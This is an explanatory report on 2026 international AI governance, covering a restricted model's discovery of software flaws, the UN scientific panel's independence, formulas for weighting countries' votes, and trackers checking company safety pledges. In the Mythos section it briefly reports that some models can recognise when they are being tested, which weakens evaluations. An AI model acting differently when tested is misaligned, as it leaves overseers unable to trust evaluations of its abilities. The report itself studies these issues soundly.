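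In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name too and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who served on a UN advisory body on AI, attributed the choice of "measurement" to political preferences, according to Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026), a record of a session in New Delhi. She is probably right about the motive, but "measurement" is a fair name for what the institutes do best, because tests can show what a model can do much more easily than they can show that it is safe.

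### What science could settle about Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos model shows where the experts' role ends. The flaws it found include a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely with two malformed data packets. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

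Programmers can check such claims by inspecting the code for the reported flaws. These checks show whether the model can find serious flaws that specialists have missed, but determining whether only Mythos could have found them would require testing other models with the same time and money.

Governments would have learned less from a failed test, partly because some models can recognise a test. A model that finds a flaw has shown it has the ability, but when it finds nothing, the testers may have prompted it badly or stopped too soon. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have sometimes drawn more hacking ability out of a model than its developer's tests found.

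How much danger the ability creates is also a factual question, but a harder one. It depends on how many attackers could use the model, how quickly software makers fix flaws and how soon a competitor releases a similar model. Bengio and colleagues thought it uncertain whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

The gap between what a model can do and the danger it poses is even wider in biology. One model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures, but someone who wants to make a weapon also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Researchers use harmless substitute tasks to study whether people could make one, partly because a realistic study could break national security laws or weapons treaties.

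Suppose experts had settled all of this for a model like Mythos. They agree that keeping it restricted for one more week would prevent a 1% chance of an attack costing $5 billion, an expected benefit of $50 million. They also agree that the delay would cost organisations without access $30 million, because they would find and repair fewer of their own flaws. Added up, the extra week would have a net expected benefit of $20 million.

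A government could accept all of those numbers and still object. If most of the benefit goes to countries whose companies already have access, and most of the cost falls on countries whose companies don't, the second group is paying to protect the first. Another government might want a longer delay even if the expected benefit were only $20 million, because it couldn't cope with a $5 billion attack. More research wouldn't prove either government wrong. Writing about these models, the UN panel similarly describes questions of access as increasingly "matters of international policy rather than purely technical concerns".

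Experts also lack evidence about which rules work. The panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and finds that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Better research could narrow this gap. For now, the panel can tell ministers much more about what a model can do than about which law would reduce the harm.

### How independent is the UN panel?

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argue in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel's preliminary report leaves open how the panel understands, secures and demonstrates its independence. They see this as important because the panel's value comes from its independence.

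The panel has some safeguards against outside influence. Its members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. The editors who helped with the draft answered to the panel on content. The report names its donors as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation.

These are reasonable safeguards against direct orders, but they do little to address less direct influence. The membership list gives each person's country but not their employer, even though some members have held senior research posts at technology companies, such as Joëlle Barral at Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese at Salesforce. The panel needs the knowledge such people have, but readers could more easily judge the risk of bias if the list included employers and financial interests. Tucker and colleagues are right that a promise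 of independence doesn't demonstrate it, though their argument doesn't show that anyone distorted a finding.

Governments disagreed about the panel's independence while negotiating its creation. Developing countries wanted governments to have a channel for guiding the panel and a larger role in nominating its experts, while the Global North opposed any such channel, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed an advisory council that could add dissenting notes and change the report's wording by a two-thirds vote. That might have made governments more willing to stand by the report, as line-by-line approval does for the IPCC, but it would also have let them vote on the findings. The panel was ultimately given full discretion over its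 text, and no government is committed to any of it.

The panel also depends heavily on companies' evidence. Its mandate is to assess existing research, and its account of Mythos relies largely on Anthropic's own publications, with some figures from Mozilla. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, therefore went too far when he described the realities in the report as "independently verified" in a United Nations press release.

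The panel also had little time for checking. The IPCC takes six or seven years over an assessment, as the Council on Foreign Relations points out, and the panel took about three months. One sign of haste is an error in a statistic about new kinds of work. According to the main text, roughly 60% of American employment in 2018 was in jobs that didn't exist in 1940. The executive summary changes the starting year to 1945 and omits the United States, so the figure appears to describe the whole world. An error like this doesn't discredit the report, but it matters because most ministers will read only the summary.

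### Failures outside the model

Virginia Dignum, one of Tucker's co-authors, has a broader objection to the way experts discuss safety. She co-hosted the New Delhi session for the ACM, an international association of computing professionals, and said there that AI systems cause harm because they are "embedded in institutional, economic and political systems", and not simply because of flaws in a model, its data or its training. Lourino Chemane, who leads work on Mozambique's national AI strategy, similarly described safety as protecting people as well as systems. He wanted lawyers, teachers, social scientists and affected communities to help write the policy.

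Yannis Ioannidis, the ACM's president, disagreed in part. He saw no social issue in the safety of the technology itself, and would let technical work proceed freely while regulating the technology's input data and uses.

The UN panel's evidence mostly supports Dignum. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, and saved thousands from preventable blindness, but a network of clinics was there to treat the people it identified. The same software would achieve much less in a district with no eye doctor. In Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". That is a flaw in the model, but the risk to patients depends on whether the hospital tested the system in Tigrinya and has somebody who would notice the error.

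The panel accepts much of this argument and says evaluators should test the whole system in use, including the people who use it. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the report but describes as sensible its point that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm.

If Dignum is right, governments need a wider range of experts, and a good test result from London or Washington can't show that a system is safe to use in a hospital in Maputo. But some dangers don't depend much on local conditions. A model that helps an attacker break into a widely used operating system threatens Mozambique whether or not anyone there uses the model, and testing the model remains the most direct way to find out whether it has that ability.

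### Scientists from rival countries

Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) makes the most hopeful claim for expert bodies. It argues that scientist-led venues such as the International AI Safety Report can have a strong depoliticising effect and build trust in scientific findings between rival countries. Chatham House expects more from these venues than from a crowded summit.

There is some evidence for this. China remained on the Safety Report's advisory panel after the United States left. Two American and two Chinese members helped write the UN report, along with colleagues from Russia, Iran and Israel. Ressa said that differences between nations were not the hardest part of the work, and that scientists from every region looked at the same evidence and "arrived at the same place". She is describing her own panel, so her account may be favorable, but 40 people from such different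 countries produced a shared text in a few months.

Trust among scientists hasn't yet extended to their governments. Washington declined to back one of the reports and voted against appointing the scientists who wrote the other, although Americans worked on both. Chatham House acknowledges that many international efforts can't begin without American and Chinese support. Rivals may also find it easier to agree on a text that requires nothing of them, as with the summit declarations. A better sign of trust would be a government accepting a finding that its own companies dislike. The panel's next annual report, which will inform the Dialogue's second session, could provide an opportunity.

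## How much should population, markets and politics count beside expertise?

Even when experts agree on what a model can do, governments may disagree about what to do next. During the week of the New Delhi summit, a column in the Indian newspaper The Goan, *India AI Impact Summit and rise of development-first AI* (2026), predicted that "demographic weight, market scale, and political leverage" would shape AI governance along with technical consensus.

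### A prediction and a judgement

The claim that populous countries with large markets should have more influence is a separate one, though readers could easily take the column to mean that too. Rich donors influence many elections, but hardly anyone concludes that they should.

The prediction is partly right. Large markets change what developers do if the customers bring in enough revenue and the government could manage without the service. Political leverage counts for more, but the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, used it most effectively in 2026. Population alone has the weakest record. Tusharika Deka (2026) argues in E-International Relations that India turned its size into diplomatic visibility and made itself attractive as a testing ground for AI, but remains more a partner in deployment than an innovator. The Goan's columnist also accepts that a country which depends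 on foreign chips may find its position "rhetorically powerful but structurally constrained".

Whether population and markets should count depends on the question. A vote by ninety governments cannot change how dangerous a model is. But the number of people affected may well matter when governments decide how much risk to accept, who gets a restricted model first and who pays for precautions. The arguments below are mostly about these three decisions, because experts have no special authority on them.

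### Why adopting countries should have a say

The most familiar argument is that people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, which philosophers call the all-affected principle. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) applies this principle to the UN dialogue, which the centre wants to reflect the people AI governs as well as those who build it.

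A widely used model affects nearly everybody a little, and the principle doesn't settle how much say a slightly affected person should have, or whether governments should exercise it. Its supporters can reply that influence should increase with the size of the stake. A flaw in a common operating system would then give every country a claim to influence, while bad machine translation into Tigrinya would give Eritrea and Ethiopia a much stronger claim than Canada. That is sensible, but it means no single set of weights will suit every subject.

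A more practical argument is that rules fail if the organisations that use AI don't apply them. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes concerns that European-style laws may not suit the economies and social norms of the countries that copy them, and that some of these countries lack the capacity to enforce them. For example, a rule that a person must supervise a diagnostic system achieves little in a clinic with one nurse, so people who know such clinics should help write it.

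This argument is strong for rules about deployment but weak for rules about training frontier models, which only a few companies do. Helping to negotiate an agreement also doesn't guarantee that a country will support it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped to negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding international treaty on the subject, but according to Okolo and Raji, none of them had signed it by July 2025.

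People in adopting countries also notice harms that laboratories miss. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists environmental damage and threats to African values among its main categories of risk, partly because of the continent's experience with mining and oil spills. An Indian research centre and an international digital rights coalition asked the UN dialogue to look beyond frontier dangers such as nuclear and biological risks and give priority to cybersecurity, human rights and democracy (CCG and GNI, 2026). They also asked it to draw on the experience of vulnerable people.

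One could answer that knowledge is a reason to listen to someone, not to give their government more votes. A nurse in Maputo can report a dangerous error to a scientific panel regardless of Mozambique's share of the vote. But people who have evidence but no power are easy to ignore. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, point out that researchers and affected communities documented many of the harms under discussion years ago, and little was done. They want formal routes for this evidence to change the dialogue's priorities and findings. Such routes would probably help the nurse more than a larger vote for her government.

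The Goan's columnist adds that exclusion from AI is itself a harm. For large developing economies, the columnist argues, the most dangerous AI is the kind they can't use because it costs too much or doesn't work in their languages. If caution in California delays a good eye-screening system by a year, some people in rural India will lose their sight. When most frontier laboratories are in a few wealthy countries, their calls to slow down can also look like an attempt to stay ahead.

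Aneja and Gupta reject part of this reasoning, the assumption that more access to AI is desirable in itself, because it leaves out who profits and whether the systems work. The diplomats who led the UN dialogue took a position between the two, calling for building "capacity, not access alone", according to their summary in UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. This is a better version of the argument from exclusion, because a health ministry with enough skilled staff can use a good system and refuse a bad one.

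### Why their weight should have limits

The main argument against giving adopting countries much weight is that most of them can't restrain a frontier developer. A vote by Fiji for a pause in training wouldn't delay any model, whereas the United States took Anthropic's newest models off the market with one letter.

However, a government that can restrain a company may not be willing to. The states with frontier developers also gain the most from those developers' success, so a forum for those states alone might be lenient. The Netherlands and Taiwan have no frontier developer, but they could slow one down through the hardware companies based there. CFG, a Brussels think tank, told the UN dialogue that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia control the main choke points in AI hardware and answer to neither the state that trains a model nor the state that uses it. This overstates the companies' independence,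 since Washington licenses many of their exports.

The ability to restrain developers may also be a better reason to give a state heavier duties than to give it extra votes. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes "common but differentiated responsibilities" as a ground rule. The phrase comes from climate negotiations, where it means that all states share a problem but those that did more to cause it and can do more about it should carry more of the burden. Under this principle, the United States could have the strictest duty to test models without the largest say over the rules. The obvious weakness is that it could refuse to join.

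Another objection is that leverage doesn't entitle a state to influence. If India won a concession by threatening to close its market, this would show that the company wanted Indian customers, not that the demand was fair. But control of chips and models is also leverage, so anyone who dismisses India's market on these grounds can't treat American compute as a qualification to govern. A better reason to give developer states a special role is that they are legally responsible for the companies and, in some cases, know more about the models.

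A government also doesn't necessarily speak for its population, however large. China's 1.4 billion people can't vote the Communist Party out of office. Even in a democracy, few voters choose a government for its views on AI. Aneja and Gupta note that hierarchies of power exist within nations as well as between them. Counting population would give extra influence to some governments that use AI to watch their own citizens.

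But this problem affects every arrangement based on governments, including one vote per state. It also affects the alternatives, because nobody elected the companies, campaign groups or scientists at a summit. A body could give population weight only to elected governments, but somebody would have to judge the elections, and China would reject the rule. It seems more realistic to let population strengthen a country's claim to a seat, and to reserve some places for people from that country who don't work for its government.

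The last objection is that a larger membership produces an agreement with less substance. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warns that universal participation risks "watered-down outcomes" because one agreement has to accommodate so many interests. The New Delhi Declaration, which has 92 endorsers and doesn't mention risk, looks like a good example.

That example is less clear than it looks, because the American refusal to sign in Paris may well have weakened the New Delhi text more than the number of countries did. A small group that included the United States would have had the same difficulty. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is a strong counterexample because it has binding limits and every UN member state has joined it, helped by extra time and money for developing countries. Velasco and colleagues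 attribute its success partly to a clear scope. The comparison is limited, because manufacturers could find substitutes for the chemicals, whereas nobody has a safe substitute for a frontier model.

### A core group chosen by capability

Shortly before the Paris summit, Velasco and colleagues proposed splitting the summit series, which then had no rules for membership, into two tracks. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI, including risks that cross borders, and would produce any political declaration. Track 2 would discuss how AI can serve the public interest and would include many more countries.

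They suggest four criteria for Track 1: a country's AI capabilities, its jurisdiction over the developers of the best models, its concentration of experts, and its existing or planned regulation. On that basis they list sixteen possible members:

- the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Canada, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom
- the EU, along with France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain

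Leading AI companies would join them, possibly as observers.

Track 1 members would have a lot of power over the whole series. They would choose the host from among themselves two years ahead and agree on a long-term agenda for advanced AI. A steering committee of these members could propose guests for Track 2. The host would set the agenda for Track 2 and keep the final say over its own summit's results.

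One advantage of the proposal is that sixteen governments can negotiate in one room. They include China, which the smaller meeting at Bletchley Park left out. A fixed group could also check whether its members had kept the previous year's promises. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that critics may call a small group elitist, but argue that countries with fewer resources already take part in wider forums such as the UN.

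The membership list is harder to defend than the idea behind it. It has no member from Africa or Latin America, although Kenya belongs to the international network of safety institutes and Brazil endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Six of the sixteen places go to the EU and its member states. Several members, such as Spain and Australia, have no frontier developer to restrain, so the main argument for a capable core doesn't justify including them while excluding Brazil. Switzerland is also missing, so under these rules it could not have bid to host the Geneva summit.

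The memo has thirty authors, from British, Chinese, American and other institutions, and states that they don't all agree with every recommendation. Two of them worked at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would benefit from a place in Track 1, though that is no reason to reject the proposal.

A more serious problem is that the two tracks overlap. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, governments had to consider both a security risk and unequal access. Track 1 would presumably have handled the case, because it concerned one of the most capable models. A Brazilian bank that wanted to check its own software would then have depended on a group of sixteen governments that did not include Brazil's.

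### A role from the first draft

Okolo and Raji use "Global Majority" to mean the countries of Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced social and economic marginalisation. They argue that these countries need a significant role in originating agreements, and that inviting them to the sidelines or letting them sign a finished text isn't enough. The New Delhi summit is evidence for their view that timing matters, since officials had settled the declaration's wording well before the leaders gathered.

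Okolo and Raji propose rotating leadership and regional working groups with real decision-making power. They also want money for travel and local research, since a government that can't afford to send an expert won't have much influence over a draft. On technical standards, they suggest groups that would study how AI can work with a poor internet connection. A core group of rich countries might overlook this subject, though only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet, according to figures Okolo and Raji cite.

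They also point to what these countries have done without an invitation. In April 2025 Rwanda hosted an AI summit for Africa that drew over 2,000 delegates. Forty-nine of the African Union's 55 members supported its declaration, which came with a proposal for a $60 billion AI fund. The fund was only proposed, but the summit shows that African governments can agree on their own text before negotiating with others.

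There is less evidence that an early role changes the result. India wrote the first draft in 2026 and still produced a text that the United States could sign without giving anything up. Drafting let India choose the subjects but not control what the most powerful signatories would accept. For most developing countries, an early role is therefore worth having mainly on access, skills and standards for use, where they don't need an American company to change its plans.

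The two proposals could be combined. A core group, with seats for regions that have no frontier developer, could negotiate limits on the most capable models, while all governments drafted the rules on deployment together. Velasco and colleagues would probably worry about the size of the core group, and Okolo and Raji would probably worry about whether its regional members had real power.

### What governments and others told the UN

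The six-month consultation for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance is the best available evidence of what different groups want. Only governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), and more than 500 of the roughly 1,500 submissions asked for the process to continue after the July meeting.

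Aneja and Gupta report that over half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and that civil society sent more than any other group. This makes it hard to dismiss safety as a concern of rich Western countries, but it doesn't quite disprove the idea, because the published summary doesn't break down the answers by group within each region.

The split is weak evidence that governments don't speak for their people, because the people who write to the UN about AI are a small, self-selected part of the public. A farmer in Bihar might well agree with the Indian government that access matters more. A representative survey in each country would be a much better test.

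The groups may also have meant different things by their answers. CCG and GNI wanted a broader idea of safety that included human rights and democracy, so a group that ranked safety first was not necessarily asking for a return to the Bletchley Park agenda. Governments that put capacity first may have been thinking partly about safety, because a regulator needs trained staff to test anything. In July, Tanner and colleagues presented this split to policy specialists and asked how governance groups should prioritise the two aims. Part of the answer is that some spending serves both.

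The dialogue gives every government an equal seat. Tanner and colleagues describe it as a meeting of all 193 member states, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries, so about thirty were missing. The next session, on 3 and 4 May 2027 in New York, will have co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has fewer than 50,000 people, and from South Korea, which makes much of the world's advanced memory for AI chips.

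### How other international bodies divide seats and votes

Governments have faced this problem with nuclear technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes its civilian use and checks that states don't divert material to weapons. Under the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board of Governors designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of eight regions has no member among the ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. In practice this makes 13 seats. A conference of all members elects 22 more, with quotas for each region. Every Board member has one vote, so countries designated for their advanced technology get no extra votes.

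*A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the arguments behind this compromise, many of which sound familiar. Governments tend to argue for principles on this subject that suit their own positions. In 1956 India's delegate warned that a board dominated by industrial countries would create "a colonial situation". Belgium, whose uranium came largely from its colony in the Congo, claimed seats for producers as a right. Egypt thought that countries claiming to be the most advanced should have to prove it. By 1969 India regularly held one of the designated seats, and it welcomed an account of the statute that combined geography with the need to include the most advanced states.

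In 1977 African states made up 23% of the agency's members but held 15% of the Board's seats. When they asked for more seats, the United States argued that technology and financial contributions should count as well as geography. The delegate from Bangladesh replied that the Americans "had discovered a new definition of equitable geographical distribution".

In the 1990s an expert group reached a fair amount of agreement on the criteria for the designated seats but could not agree on how to weigh them. In 1999 the members approved enlarging the Board from 35 seats to 43, but 27 years later the change still hasn't taken effect. Enough governments must accept it, and 90% of those voting must approve a list that assigns every member to a region. The first division of seats in an AI body would probably also last a very long time.

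The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, separates providers from users. IMO (2025) lists 40 Council members. Ten are states with the largest interest in providing shipping services, and ten have the largest interest in seaborne trade. The other twenty have special interests in shipping and ensure that every major region has a seat. China and the United States are in the first group, along with Panama and Liberia, where many foreign owners register their ships. India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates are in the second.

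This is probably the closest precedent for a body that includes both developer states and adopting countries. But members vote on who fills each category, and in the latest election Russia was the only candidate to lose in the group of shipping providers, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Council 2026-2027 Elected Setting Stage for Work on Key Issues*. The IMO also has trouble changing the number of seats. In December 2021, members adopted *Resolution A.1152(32)*, which would enlarge the Council to 52 seats, divided 12, 12 and 28, but i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* lists it as not yet in force.

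The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial difficulty, goes further and gives its members different numbers of votes. These depend mainly on quotas, the amounts that members pay in. The formula that guides the quotas gives 50% of the weight to GDP, 30% to openness to trade and finance, 15% to how much a country's foreign income varies and 5% to reserves. Each member also gets the same number of basic votes, which together make up about 5.5% of the total. The members negotiate the final quotas, and China has only about 6% of the votes although its economy is roughly a sixth of the world's.

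| Body | What capability or wealth earns | What use or need earns | What statehood or region earns | Who applies the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board | 13 seats | – | 22 seats | The outgoing Board for the 13, all members for the 22 |
| IMO Council | 10 seats for providers of shipping | 10 seats for trading states | 20 seats for other states | All members, by election |
| IMF | Votes based largely on GDP | Some weight for openness and unstable income | A small equal number of basic votes | Members, in negotiations over quotas |

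### Weighing India, the United States, China and the EU

The table below shows the share of votes on AI that four powers would get if governments allocated them by formula. State count uses the 193 members of the UN. Population and GDP are rounded from UN and IMF estimates, with GDP at market exchange rates. The compute shares for the United States and China are the UN panel's figures for the largest known AI supercomputers. These leave 10% for the rest of the world, and the shares of 5% for the EU and 1% for India are assumptions.

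| Share of world total (%) | India | United States | China | EU | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 | 84.5 |
| Population | 18 | 4 | 17 | 5 | 56 |
| GDP | 4 | 26 | 17 | 18 | 35 |
| Compute | 1 | 75 | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Equal blend of all four | 5.9 | 26.4 | 12.4 | 10.5 | 44.9 |
| Equal blend without compute | 7.5 | 10.2 | 11.5 | 12.3 | 58.5 |

The blend is the average of the four shares. For India it is (0.5 + 18 + 4 + 1) ÷ 4, or 5.9%. The assumptions about compute don't change the result much. Even if India had all of the 10% of compute that the United States and China don't have, its blended share would rise only to 8.1%.

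The choice of criteria matters far more. The United States has more than twice China's share when the formula includes compute, but falls behind both the EU and China when it doesn't. Of the four, India ranks first by population, the EU by number of states, and the United States by GDP and compute, so each of these three has a reason to favor a different measure. If the EU counted as one member instead of 27, its share of the full blend would fall from 10.5% to 7.1%.

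Equal weights also favor rich countries. They buy most of the chips, so a formula with both GDP and compute counts their wealth twice. The choice of exchange rate also affects the result. Adjusting GDP for local prices would raise India's share of GDP from 4% to about 9% and its blended share from 5.9% to 7.1%. The IAEA's experts could agree on a list of criteria but not on weights, probably because any delegate could calculate who would gain.

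### When one vote counts as much as forty-nine

Vote share is also a poor measure of power. Suppose member A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. A member is decisive in a winning group if the group would lose without that member.

| Group in favour | Votes | Result | Decisive members |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | Passes | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | Passes | A and C |
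| B and C | 50 | Fails | – |
| A, B and C | 100 | Passes | A |

A is decisive in three cases, and B and C are decisive in one each. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, counts these cases and gives A three fifths of the power and B and C one fifth each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because A needs only one partner to win and can choose either of them.

If the threshold rises to 52, A and C can no longer pass anything together, so C's vote never matters and B becomes as powerful as A. B's share of the power rises from a fifth to a half, although nobody's number of votes has changed.

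This has happened in practice. In the European Economic Community of 1958, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two, and Luxembourg one. Most proposals from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five countries all had even numbers of votes, so their votes could never add up to exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never decide the result. In the IMF, by contrast, the most important decisions need 85% of the votes. The United States has about 16.5%, so it can block them alone, but India, with less than 3%, can't.

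In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose showed that one person's chance of deciding a national vote falls roughly with the square root of the number of voters. To give people in different countries equal influence over an international body, he proposed giving each country votes in proportion to the square root of its population. India has a little over four times as many people as the United States, so it would get about twice as many votes. But Penrose assumed that people vote freely and independently of one another, which isn't entirely true in any country and is especially far from true in China.

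The AI summits have no votes and no threshold for adopting a text, so a government's power over the wording depends on how much the host wants its signature. In February 2026 India, the host, had most reason to worry about whether the United States would sign.

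## Checking whether pledges were kept

The summits have no secretariat, so nobody has the job of checking what governments and companies did after they signed. Researchers, campaign groups and journalists do most of this work, nearly always from public documents. Their results show how many pledges signatories have broken and how easily a company can keep a pledge without changing what it does.

### How to check a pledge

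Checkers start by splitting a pledge into yes-or-no questions that an outsider could answer. Nobody can say for certain whether a company develops AI responsibly, so checkers might ask whether it has published a document that names a risk threshold. They also need a deadline, because without one a company can always reply that it is still working on the pledge. They then gather evidence and score each question.

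The hardest step is working out whether the company or government would have done the same thing without the pledge. Most assessments skip this step because it requires evidence about something that never happened. Without it, a company that promises what it already does will be rated fully compliant, even though the summit didn't influence its behavior.

The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars and students based at the University of Toronto, has graded G7 governments since 1996. It gives each member +1 for fully keeping a commitment, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or acting against it. It then averages the scores and turns the result into a percentage by adding 1 and dividing by 2.

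van Nieuwstadt and Goheen (2026), in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report*, graded 20 of the 148 commitments that the leaders had made in Canada a year earlier. Two were explicitly about AI. The leaders had promised to sustain investment in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI, and to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. Both commitments scored +0.75, or 88%. On small firms, for example, six of the eight members (the EU counts as one) got +1, while Japan and the United States got 0, and 6 ÷ 8 is 0.75.

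That 88% is less impressive than it sounds, because a member with work in progress already gets 50%, and a government can earn full marks on a promise to "sustain" investment by carrying on as before. The two pledges are also a small sample. Scott, in *G7 France*, counts 70 technology commitments at the 2025 summit, of which just over 67%, or about 47, were on AI.

G7 members have also done well on digital pledges in other years, scoring 94% for 2024, according to *G7 France*. But they choose what to promise, and the scores don't cover subjects they leave out. Shamir and Khullar (2025) point out in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* that the governance of leading AI models was mostly absent from the discussions in Canada.

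### What sixteen companies promised in Seoul

The company pledge made in Seoul in May 2024 is easier to check than most because it had a deadline. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. According to the text the UK government announced, companies would set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below them, and describe what they would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model. They would also explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks.

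The same text lets companies withhold details that are commercially sensitive or would increase risk. It also lets their approaches "evolve", as long as they publish their reasons. This last clause covers all eight numbered paragraphs of the pledge, including the one with the promise to stop, so a company could argue that it may weaken even that promise without breaking the pledge.

Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and Minimax later joined the original sixteen companies. The UK government added names to its page on 7 February 2025, three days before the deadline. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models and tracks company frameworks, includes the four in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, but they are not on the original list.

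### What the trackers found

The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, published grades for the sixteen original signatories nine days after the deadline. Ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. Six got an F, and the highest grade was a B− for Anthropic.

The ITU summarised the same tracker more favourably, saying that six companies fully met the commitments, four partly met them and six fell short. The two accounts agree, since the last two groups add up to ten. But "fully met" is generous when the best grade was a B−. A company could have every required element on paper and still be vague about its thresholds. The Midas Project found that even OpenAI and Microsoft were vague about theirs.

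By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Ten were original signatories, and the other two were Magic and Nvidia. METR did not count IBM's summary of its existing practices or Samsung's framework for AI on devices.

METR found thresholds based on a model's capabilities in nine of the twelve frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all three. The other six had not necessarily broken the pledge, because the Seoul text lets companies define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk. A framework without any conditions for halting development seems harder to reconcile with the pledge.

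A much stricter test produced much lower scores. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to twelve frameworks. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are unsurprising when a field a few years old is judged by the standards of much older ones. A more worrying finding was that many commitments were too vague for anyone to tell whether a company had kept them, so a company could meet the Seoul deadline with a document that made later checks harder.

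The newest assessment is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded nine companies, seven of which had signed the Seoul pledge. Nearly sixteen months after the deadline, two of those signatories, Mistral AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), had still not published a framework.

The other five had frameworks, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model became too dangerous. Some now made a pause depend on what their competitors did. The institute campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, so it has reason to judge companies severely. Still, the Seoul pledge makes no exception for what competitors do. A promise to stop only if others stop too is much weaker, even if the clause on evolving approaches technically allows it.

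Some of these conditions are older than the index suggests. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind already warned that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers took similar ones. Frameworks also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, four of them published after the large revision of February 2026. Any check of whether Anthropic kept its policy therefore has to specify the version.

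### Meta's pledge, step by step

Meta is a useful test of the whole method because it published its framework just before the deadline and its position changed afterwards. The table below splits its Seoul pledge into four parts and scores each on the G7 scale. The scores are illustrative and don't come from any of the trackers.

| Part of the pledge | December 2025 | June 2026 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
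| Publish a framework by 10 February 2025 | +1 | +1 | Published days before the Paris summit |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | +1 | 0 | A critical threshold in 2025; by 2026 a reviewer found thresholds "undisclosed" |
| Promise to stop if the risk can't be reduced | +1 | 0 | Clear in 2025; weakened by 2026 |
| Show that it follows the framework | 0 | 0 | Meta reports substantial implementation, but has no auditing mechanism |
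| Average | +0.75 (88%) | +0.25 (63%) | |

The company's score falls by 25 percentage points, although it met the deadline and still has a framework. An assessment made only on the day of the deadline would have missed the drop.

The result also depends on the grader. The scale gives −1 for acting against a commitment, and a strict grader might give Meta that score for weakening its promise to stop. With −1 in that row, the average for June 2026 would be 0, or 50%. Both scores rest on the same evidence, so a ten-point difference between two companies may be due more to how they were graded than to what they did.

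Meta had no framework when it signed the pledge in Seoul, and it published one in the last days before Paris, so the deadline probably affected at least the timing. But California and the EU were about to require similar documents, so the pledge may only have led Meta to publish sooner than it otherwise would have.

Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, before any AI summit had taken place, so it can't be credited to the Seoul summit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks when they signed, though Google DeepMind had released its own only days before the summit, which may have influenced it. Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework by December 2025, so at most seven can be credited to the summit, or eight if Google DeepMind's is included.

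### Eight promises to the White House

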